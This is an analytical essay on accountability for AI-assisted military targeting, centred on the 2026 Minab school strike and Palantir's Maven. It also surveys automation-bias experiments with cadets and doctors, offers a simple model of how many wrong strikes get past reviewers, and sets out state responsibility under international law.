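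A criminal case from Arizona fits her account. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez had been looking away from the road, but Uber had given her the dull job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and the car's software had failed to classify Herzberg correctly.

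Elish's account needs some adjustment for war, because military operators often escape punishment, as they did after the Vincennes shootdown. An army may attribute a death to "human error" to deflect blame from its equipment, then excuse the operator by calling the error honest. The death is still attributed to the operator, but nobody is punished much for it.

Experiments also suggest that people are lenient towards machines when a human shares control. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues had people read about crashes in cars controlled by both a human and a machine. Participants mostly blamed whichever one had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers worried that the public would therefore underreact to faults in automated cars.

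Markus Kneer and Markus Christen, however, presented a version of Sparrow's story to people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), they report that many participants were willing to hold the autonomous weapon itself morally responsible, and that participants blamed the humans less when such a weapon was involved. If courts or the public shared this tendency, a commander could benefit from calling a weapon autonomous.

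The difference may arise because the driver in the car study could have corrected the machine, whereas Sparrow's aircraft makes its own decision. People's judgements also seem to depend on whether they think the decision-maker is under orders. In *AI in the Sky*, Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone that had to decide whether to launch a missile at terrorists and risk killing a child. More than 80 per cent of those willing to judge the machines thought that each should launch. But participants were less inclined to see the machines than the pilot as part of a chain of command, so they justified and blamed the decisions differently.

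These studies used short written stories, and the participants were not judges or military investigators. They had no careers or contracts to protect, and they saw no record naming the analyst who gave approval. The car study is probably the closer comparison for AI decision-support systems, because a person can always reject the recommendation. If that person has twenty seconds and no access to the evidence, his approval may do little to protect civilians, but he will still be the easiest person to blame.

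## The Minab school strike of 28 February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces had prepared their targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and plan strikes. In the following months, different people blamed the software, the analysts who supplied its data, the officers who trusted it and the politicians who had cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians.

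The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. The fullest account of them is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg News investigation published in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. Officials directly involved in the inquiry, speaking on condition of anonymity, attributed the disaster to an accumulation of smaller decisions and several missed chances to prevent it, rather than to a single catastrophic decision.

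### A school on file as a military site

The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances separating the school from the base, apparently built by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch, with play markings on the ground. The school also operated openly. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, reports that even a scan of Iranian business listings was enough to find it.

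At least one American analyst detected changes to the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. More than six years later, the main database still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

The analyst's note was useless to the targeting staff because it was in a system that was not linked to the main database. How much blame the analyst deserves is unclear, because nobody has said publicly whether he or she could edit the main database or told someone who could. If the analyst had no way to correct the entry, the fault lies with the people who ran the two systems without linking them.

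### From the database to the missiles

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Pentagon officials had to identify strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the attack, gave high priority to the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Its staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

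Maven draws on more than 150 sources of data. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Albergotti reports that the software can suggest targets and help staff rank them, but it isn't clear whether the software or a person first proposed the school. Either way, the proposal would have relied on the same false record.

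Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, described how a fixed site like this one normally reaches an attack list. Centcom maintains a list of targets compiled over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images of the site pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone requested this for Minab. The walls had been standing for about nine years, so the software would have needed an image from before they were built to detect them as a change. Comparing an image from February with one from January would not have revealed them.

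Lack of time is a weak excuse for not checking a building that had stood in the same place for years. If looking up a site on a map, in business listings and in a recent photograph takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. Analysts could have checked the school this way at any time since 2017, though the method wouldn't work for a moving missile launcher.

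Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Pentagon's specialists in civilian harm did not review the Minab site either, partly because their teams had been cut and partly because of a decision not to involve them in planning and operations. The Biden administration had built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Under Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, the Pentagon cut several of them by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in total. Centcom's team went from ten people to one.

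Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory. Reviewers map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess whether civilians are likely to be there and develop less dangerous ways to attack. It is uncertain whether they would have questioned the Minab site, but someone assigned to map its surroundings is more likely to find a school than someone trying to finish a list of naval targets.

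The missiles hit the two-storey building and its grounds on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Within hours, some Pentagon personnel knew the United States was responsible.

### How many people died

There has been no final accounting of the casualties, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News. Minab's prosecutor gave the most detailed count, announcing a final toll of 156 in early April. According to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, the dead were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician at a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher.

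| Source | Total deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, early April, quoted by DeCamp | 156, including the unborn child | 120 pupils |
| Crootof, April | At least 175 | "Mainly schoolgirls" |
| Los Angeles Times, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Iranian state media, quoted by Gulf News in September | 168 | Most of the dead |

Many reports call the school a girls' school, and UN investigators said on 4 March that most of the victims appeared to be schoolgirls aged seven to 12, according to TimesLIVE (2026). The prosecutor's later count, however, includes 73 boys and 47 girls.

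YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) gives the UN investigators' own figure as at least 156. This matches the prosecutor's total but may not independently confirm it, because Reuters' account of the investigators' report attributed the toll to Iranian officials. Iran's government has an interest in a high number, but its prosecutor gave a lower figure than its state media, which makes his count somewhat more believable. The differences between the figures would not change the legal analysis.

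### Four explanations

| Date | Who gave it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Unnamed sources, to Albergotti | Human analysts missed the school or failed to record it, and AI was not to blame |
| 23 April | Crootof | The Pentagon used a deeply flawed process to select targets |
| September | Officials from the Pentagon inquiry, to the Los Angeles Times | Outdated intelligence, rushed planning, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI |
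| September | Palantir, to the Los Angeles Times | Palantir is not responsible for the data, and nothing shows that its software was at fault |

Within days of the strike, people suspected that AI was at fault. The Pentagon had just quarrelled in public with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a language model that Maven used to scan and summarise documents. Albergotti's sources rejected the suspicion and blamed the analysts who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists long before a war. They said these analysts had failed to recognise changes in the images, and had either missed public information about the school or left it out of the database.

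Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human analysts. That may be true of software instructed to look for schools, but Centcom had AI software, and the school still passed through it onto the target list.

By September, the officials from the Pentagon inquiry were describing a different problem, that some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this. A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

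Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts confirmed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract provides. Palantir employs several former senior officers, some of whom work inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running. Centcom's staff could therefore have asked them what Maven checked, and Palantir's employees had some opportunity to notice the misunderstanding. This does not settle whether the company could be liable.

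The accounts from March and September can both be true. Albergotti's sources denied that AI had mistaken the school for a military building, while the officials said that people had trusted AI to catch a mistake other people had made. The officials' account deserves more weight because they had worked on the inquiry and most of what they described counts against their own institution. But they remained anonymous and told the reporters that they could share only part of what they knew.

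### Crootof's argument about process

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, thinks the strike resulted from a flawed decision-making process, and that this matters more than whether AI was involved. In her view, AI can speed up such a process and extend it to more targets. Having a human in the loop does not fix the process, because people defer to machines and misread their displays.

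Crootof argues that the Pentagon already knew how to protect civilians better. In August 2022 it published an action plan on civilian harm, which included instructions to use AI tools to reduce the risk. It then adopted a formal policy, hired about 166 people and set up institutions to carry it out. Hegseth scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts. Crootof also rejects the idea that protecting civilians makes an army less effective. Researchers who studied US special operations found that missions succeeded more often as the rate of civilian harm fell.

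When she wrote in April, she could say only that bad data had probably led to the strike. The account officials gave in September largely supports her, since the data were wrong and the specialists on civilian harm had no part in the planning. Her figure of 166 posts also fits a cut of about 90 per cent that left fewer than 20.

The false entry is older than the cuts, which weakens this argument. The database was already out of date in 2019 and apparently stayed that way while the new teams had most of their staff. Those teams were probably not checking every old entry on a list that went back decades. Restoring them would reduce the risk to other schools, but someone would also have to re-examine the list.

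In September, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. According to DeCamp, it accuses Hegseth of dismantling protections for civilians and removing the most senior military lawyers before the strike. These decisions could have made mistakes more likely across the campaign, but proving that any one decision caused the deaths in Minab would be much harder.

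### The UN mission's finding

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran is a group of experts that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. In its report, published in September 2026, the mission also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity for violently suppressing protests.

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had hit the school and that the attack was a war crime. ICC judges apply the "reasonable grounds to believe" standard when deciding whether to issue an arrest warrant, and it requires much less proof than a conviction. The report is not legally binding.

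According to Gulf News, the experts concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. That rules out two less blameworthy explanations, a stray missile and damage from an attack on the base next door. The experts also called the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use.

*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, meaning it went ahead despite that risk. In the mission's view, the failure to update the targeting intelligence and confirm that the building was military was worse than negligence.

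The mission classified the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack. Under the law of war, even a precise strike on a single building is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective. The mission seems to have reasoned that attackers who have not established what a building is cannot claim to be directing their missiles at a military objective. A defence lawyer would answer that the planners did have a specific objective in mind, a Revolutionary Guard facility, and were wrong about the building. On that view, they breached the duty to take precautions but did not necessarily commit a crime.

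The finding also concerns the United States as a whole, and a state can hold information that no single official has. The 2019 analyst knew that the site had changed. Someone at Centcom may have known that nobody had checked the entry recently, and someone else may have known that the teams on civilian harm had been left out. To convict an officer, a prosecutor would have to show what that officer knew on the day he approved the target. Investigators should therefore start with whoever approved the first day's list and ask whether that person knew how old the records were.

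The US government rejected the report without publicly addressing its evidence. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the Human Rights Council had spent decades "spouting unserious nonsense" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the Trump administration had withdrawn from the council.

President Trump's explanation has changed several times. In March he suggested Iran might be responsible because "other nations have Tomahawks", according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). In June he cited an investigation and said nobody had purposely attacked a girls' school. On 14 July he told Fox News he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. His June statement is compatible with the UN mission's finding of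 recklessness.

### Old data or a commander in the building

Press accounts differ on why US forces considered the school a target. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said an old record classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to The Straits Times, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it.

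The two explanations may be compatible. Planners who believed that the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard would have found it easy to believe that one of its commanders was inside. The Straits Times mentions both the report about the commander and the failure to update the targeting data. But it is unclear how the mission learned about the commander, since the Pentagon has released none of its findings and the officials from its inquiry did not mention him in their published account.

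The answer affects who is responsible. If planners attacked the building because of an old database entry, investigators should look at the people who maintained the database and those who relied on it. If they attacked because of a fresh report about a commander, somebody made a new judgement about the site shortly before the strike and had a new reason to look at recent pictures of it. No evidence so far supports the worst version, in which planners knew the building was a school and attacked because they thought a commander was in it. They would then have had to weigh his death against those of the children, and the case would resemble the attack on Ibrahim Biari in Gaza more than a mistake over old data.

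### Whether the tool worked and whether people foresaw the harm

On present evidence, the strike was deliberate in the sense that people chose this building and the missiles hit it. Those people apparently mistook the school for a military facility. Nobody has shown that any software malfunctioned.

The case therefore looks most like the hypothetical one in which an old record lists a clinic as a barracks. Maven apparently processed a record marked "Revolutionary Guard", and the record was wrong. The main difference is that an American analyst had noticed changes at the school, while nobody in the hypothetical case had noticed the clinic.

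The verdict on the software could still change if Maven's specification, which is not public, required it to warn users about old or inconsistent records. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a person familiar with the matter. This is some evidence that the specification had no such requirement, since Palantir probably wouldn't have needed to add the function if Maven already did the same thing. The new function has reportedly caught some anomalies already, which suggests that the Pentagon could have asked for such a check before the war.

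Even that function might not have prevented the strike on the school. Software can warn that an entry is nine years old if the entry is dated, but it can't find a note in a system it has no access to. It is not publicly known whether Maven's sources included the system with the analyst's remarks.

No public evidence shows that anyone who approved the strike knew the building was a school. But the leaders who demanded so many strikes at such speed could have foreseen that some targets would be wrong. If only one entry in 200 was out of date, five of the first 1,000 targets would have been mistakes. The same leaders had also removed most of the people whose job was to look for such errors. They and the officers who approved targets without finding out what Maven checked bear more responsibility than the analyst, who at least wrote the changes down. Anyone who launched the missiles on coordinates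 supplied by others probably bears very little.

### The unpublished Pentagon report

By early March, a preliminary internal review had found that the United States was probably responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, ordered a full investigation that month, and in May he told Congress he was committed to transparency. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). On 13 July, lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 8 October, more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth with further questions.

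Officials have said that by September the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October, people familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that nobody had made a final decision on the date, and that a Pentagon official described the investigation as ongoing. By early December, the Pentagon had apparently still not published the report.

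Congress may try to force the Pentagon to release its report. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill contains a provision by Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, that would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to submit it to the committee. The Senate's draft would also require the release of this report and other investigations of civilian harm, and in October negotiators were still working on a joint text. The House version would not require the Pentagon to show the report to the public or to the victims' families. It also has a loophole, because the 30 days don't begin as long as the Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing.

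## How well human approvers catch a tool's mistakes

Some US staff who prepared the Minab strike reportedly expected their software to catch errors in the data, although the people approving the targets were also supposed to catch them. Human approval protects civilians only if the approver notices a wrong recommendation and rejects it. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Researchers have tested how well military cadets, doctors and members of the public catch such errors.

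### What an approver needs

Suppose software recommends bombing a house because it has identified long metal tubes in the yard as rockets. The owner is a plumber and the tubes are water pipes. An analyst has to approve or reject the recommendation.

To catch the software's mistakes, a human approver needs evidence from another source, such as fresh drone footage or a local business register. Armies often lose this independent check without noticing. Two reviewers who each independently catch half of all errors will together catch three-quarters, but if both read the same misleading summary, the second may catch nothing that the first missed. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), a study of drone teams, warns that a flawed AI can lead several operators to make the same error and leave them confident that they are right.

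She also needs time. She can look up the owner's trade in ten minutes, but one Israeli officer described a review time of twenty seconds, in which she can do little more than read the label. Software often reduces the time for each target because it lets fewer people process more of them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in a US army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a similar danger for a fighter pilot supervising drones, who might miss the one civilian aircraft on a rapidly generated list of targets.

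An analyst's training has to cover both how to operate the software and the errors it tends to make. An analyst who knows that it confuses pipes with rockets will look again when it identifies a rocket. This knowledge goes out of date when the supplier updates the software or the army moves it to another region. People can also become less careful when the software performs well. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors by following automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Trainees therefore need practice with wrong recommendations.

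The display should show the analyst how uncertain the recommendation is and let her open the evidence behind it. Language models make this harder because they present even incorrect results in fluent, confident prose, as Küsters and Conradie point out in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (2026). According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the original photograph would probably help the analyst more than a paragraph explaining why the tubes look like rockets.

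Finally, the approver must be free to reject a target. If her superior demands a written reason for every rejection but none for an approval, she will find it easier to approve. Daily quotas have the same effect. Küsters and Conradie argue that the United States and Israel formally give people the power to veto each target, but that incentives, speed and opaque software make real control improbable.

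### How many wrong strikes get through

A simple formula shows how the number of wrong strikes depends on both the tool and its reviewers:

**Expected wrong strikes = N × e × (1 − d)**

N is the number of targets nominated, e is the share of them that are wrong, and d is the share of the wrong ones that reviewers reject. The formula assumes the army attacks every target reviewers approve.

| Targets nominated (N) | Share wrong (e) | Share of wrong targets rejected (d) | Expected wrong strikes |
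|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 50 |

If a tool nominates 1,000 targets with an error rate of 10 per cent, 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers who reject half of the wrong targets allow 50 wrong strikes, and reviewers who reject a tenth allow 90. If a better tool halves the error rate but nominates ten times as many targets, 500 are wrong, and reviewers who reject half of those allow 250 wrong strikes. To get back to 50, they would have to reject nine in ten of the wrong targets.

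They would also have much less time for each target. A team that can spend nearly ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets has less than one minute for each of 10,000. Unless the army hires more analysts, d will probably fall as N rises.

The value of d also depends on how reliable reviewers believe the tool to be. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model reviewing another system's drafts. When the model was told that 3 per cent of drafts contained errors, although the true rate was 30 per cent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When it was told the true rate, it looked something up in all 40. A wrong figure got through in 22.5 per cent of the reviews with the false rate and in none of those with the true one. The model corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so errors got through because it hadn't looked. Human reviewers may behave differently,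 but an army that exaggerates a tool's accuracy to its staff risks the same result.

The formula doesn't account for correct targets that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer could get a perfect d by rejecting everything, so anyone who measures d should also report how many correct targets the reviewer rejected. Public accounts of Lavender and Maven give no figure for d, and experiments can only suggest what it might be.

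### Experiments with military tasks

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an early large study of automation bias in a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had ten seconds, or seven in some rounds. They then usually received a recommendation from an adviser, described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

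People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI. Participants also changed their answers more often when the task was harder or when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Those who had done well in practice rounds changed their answers less often. But changing an answer was often right, so these figures measure the adviser's influence and can't be used as estimates of d.

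In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. The cadets also paid more attention to evidence of reliability. They switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested, which made almost no difference to the civilians.

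The 8.3 per cent covers only cadets who changed their answer, so concluding that cadets catch 92 per cent of errors would overstate their performance. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice also confirmed the mistakes of people who had already chosen wrongly. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the test, about 31 in every 100 wrong recommendations would have ended in a wrong answer, 23 because the cadet had already made the same mistake and eight because the advice changed a correct answer. That would make d about 0.7. The same rough calculation gives only about a third for the civilians, who got about half of the practice rounds right, so the cadets' advantage came partly from being better at recognising aircraft.

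*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested people who couldn't check the advice against the picture, as the cadets usually could. In two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants, people saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify the symbol from memory. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they then decided whether to fire a simulated missile.

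When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants changed their minds 65.1 per cent of the time even when the machine gave its advice in a text box.

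Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and the participants were not soldiers. The contrast with the cadets still suggests that access to the evidence matters a great deal. An analyst who sees a score but can't open the photograph behind it is in much the same position as someone trying to remember a symbol that has disappeared.

Advice may also affect approvers' moral judgements. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then faced a fictional choice between losing soldiers and losing civilians. After the adviser recommended sacrificing the civilians to minimise total deaths, 30 cadets changed their choice, in almost the same proportion for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting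 civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their minds because they had to choose again. But proportionality also requires an approver to weigh lives, and these results give some reason to worry that a recommendation would affect that judgement.

### Experiments with doctors

Doctors are a useful comparison because they are experts who must decide whether to accept a machine's advice when someone's life may depend on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They received suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

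When the suggested rating was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8 per cent of the mammograms correctly, down from 79.7 per cent when it was right. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. If military reviewers did no better, a list with 100 wrong targets would lead to about 80 wrong strikes with inexperienced reviewers and 55 with very experienced ones. But the researchers supplied the suggestions themselves instead of using a real product, and nearly a third of those after the first ten were wrong, so the figures may not apply to a working hospital, let alone a military headquarters.

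Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial of wrong advice from a language model. Its registration, *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, lists 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in ChatGPT or a similar model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the researchers gave half of them suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Those doctors were free to ignore the suggestions, but their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. The newsletter calls this a 14-point reduction, perhaps after a statistical adjustment, but the averages are 11.6 points apart. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial measured the effect of wrong advice rather than the effect of using AI.

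Experiments may exaggerate how often professionals make such errors at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of bias or none. An intelligence analyst has expertise and a strong reason to care about the result, but may have far less time than those experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions.

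### When people trust the tool too little

People also reject good advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 systematic review which found that relying on AI too little is more common than relying on it too much, and research on judges who ignored helpful bail recommendations. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through medical cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76 per cent and those who couldn't had 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access apparently gained very little from a good tool.

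Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of all the trials they analysed. That figure is probably too high, because the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, and people would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations to reach it. The count seems to include cases in which the person's answer was already correct and the AI agreed with it, so there was nothing to change.

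Too little trust in the software can kill civilians when its output is a warning. For example, an officer may dismiss a correct warning that there is a school beside the target. False alarms are a common cause of such distrust, according to *Trusting the Tool*. An officer who has seen 190 false warnings in a day may not read the next one.

The USS Vincennes shootdown shows how hard it can be to tell whether people trusted a computer too much or too little. Crootof attributes the shootdown to automation bias, but Kahn and colleagues cite it as a case in which the crew rejected correct information from the computer. The US Navy's findings fit the second account better.

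### The case that AI helps reviewers

People make many targeting errors without AI, and software can search far more material than an analyst could read before a strike. Palantir's engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that their optional AI tools can scan news reports, social media posts and aid workers' documents for signs of civilians. The tools can also detect people who are in an area temporarily and would not appear on a no-strike list. An analyst confirms or rejects each detection. For the plumber's house, such a search might find an advertisement for his business.

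AI could also make careful reviews faster. David Deptula, a retired US general, told the magazine that planners in the 2015 campaign against Islamic State in Syria sometimes waited more than 45 days for approval of a target. He blamed rules that, for some targets, required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. If software could establish more quickly whether civilians were present, commanders might not have to choose between a long delay and a weaker check.

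Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, believes AI could help militaries harm fewer civilians. She suggests using it to predict more accurately how a weapon would damage critical civilian infrastructure. But she also sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the time it takes to understand who lives around a target.

Software that proposes targets raises N, but other software can raise d by checking them. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 100 wrong ones and human reviewers reject 50 of those. If a separate program then catches 30 of the remaining 50, and the reviewers act on its warnings, the number of wrong strikes falls from 50 to 20. The benefit would be much smaller if the program searched the same outdated database that had produced the errors.

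Experiments support part of this case. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. Horowitz and Kahn found that knowledge of AI helped people who had little confidence in their own ability make good use of its advice. Participants with the least background in AI were right about half the time when they changed their answers, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

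Evidence from war is much weaker. Palantir is describing its own product, and the function it added to Maven after the Minab strike has only reportedly caught some anomalies. Küsters and Conradie say there is no evidence that AI targeting is reducing civilian casualties and that the existing evidence suggests the opposite. They rely partly on the high civilian death toll in Gaza, but Israel also loosened its limits on civilian deaths there, so the software's effect can't be determined from the toll. The case for AI as an additional check is plausible if the army keeps the number of targets the same and uses the time saved to examine them. If commanders use that time to attack more targets, the formula shows that the benefit could easily disappear.

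### When it is fair to blame the approver

It is hard to justify blaming an analyst for an error she could not have caught, even if she approved the target. One way to judge whether she could have caught it is to give other trained analysts the same file, display and time limit. If nine in ten reject the target, she should have to explain why she approved it, but if only one in ten does, the working conditions are probably at fault.

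If the analyst reviewing the plumber's house had twenty seconds and saw only the words "rocket store", she could not have found out about the pipes, and blaming her would not prevent the same mistake from happening again. If she had ten minutes and a clear photograph that she never opened, she could have prevented the strike. An analyst who signs a statement that she has verified a target when she hasn't is responsible for that false statement, even if a proper check would have missed the error. One who knows that she can't check the targets, and could safely refuse to approve them, bears some responsibility for continuing.

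When the approver had no real chance of catching a mistake, investigators should look at whoever decided how many targets to nominate, accepted the tool's error rate, set the time for each review and told staff how far to trust the tool. A commander who raises the number of targets from 1,000 to 10,000 without adding reviewers can expect more wrong strikes, even if he never sees an individual file. Kahn and colleagues argue that if official procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the resulting errors come from decisions at the top of the organisation, not from the operator's automation bias.

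## What states and suppliers owe

If an analyst had no real chance of catching an error, and the officers above her committed no crime, a criminal court can do nothing for the family in the house they bombed. But someone can owe compensation without having committed a crime, and the obvious candidates are the state that carried out the strike and the company that supplied the software.

### Attribution, breach and reparation

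The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Lawyers widely regard the articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty. Under them, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, and it then owes reparation.

Conduct is attributable to a state when the law treats it as the state's own. Soldiers are organs of the state, so what they do on duty is attributable to the state even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. Suppose an air force bombs two houses and kills the families inside. A colonel chose the first house because he wanted the family dead. The second bomb hit the wrong house because a software fault had swapped the coordinates of two buildings. Both strikes are attributable to the state because members of its armed forces carried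 them out, regardless of the colonel's motive or who caused the fault.

Pacholska argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Israel Law Review, 2022) that AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility. Some scholars have claimed that a state would not be responsible for a fully autonomous machine it could not control. She answers that a commander decided to use the machine, and his decision is attributable to the state. She worries that this could be unfair to a commander whose weapon had passed its tests and then failed in familiar conditions, since the state's responsibility would depend on his having broken the law. She suggests treating the machine itself as an agent of the state, though this has never been done in practice. This approach is unnecessary for an AI decision-support system, because a person approves each strike.

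A breach is harder to establish after a malfunction than after a planned attack. The colonel's attack on civilians clearly breached the rule of distinction. In the swapped-coordinates case, the state breached its duty to take precautions if its staff skipped a feasible check. Lawyers disagree about whether the state breached any duty if staff made every feasible check.

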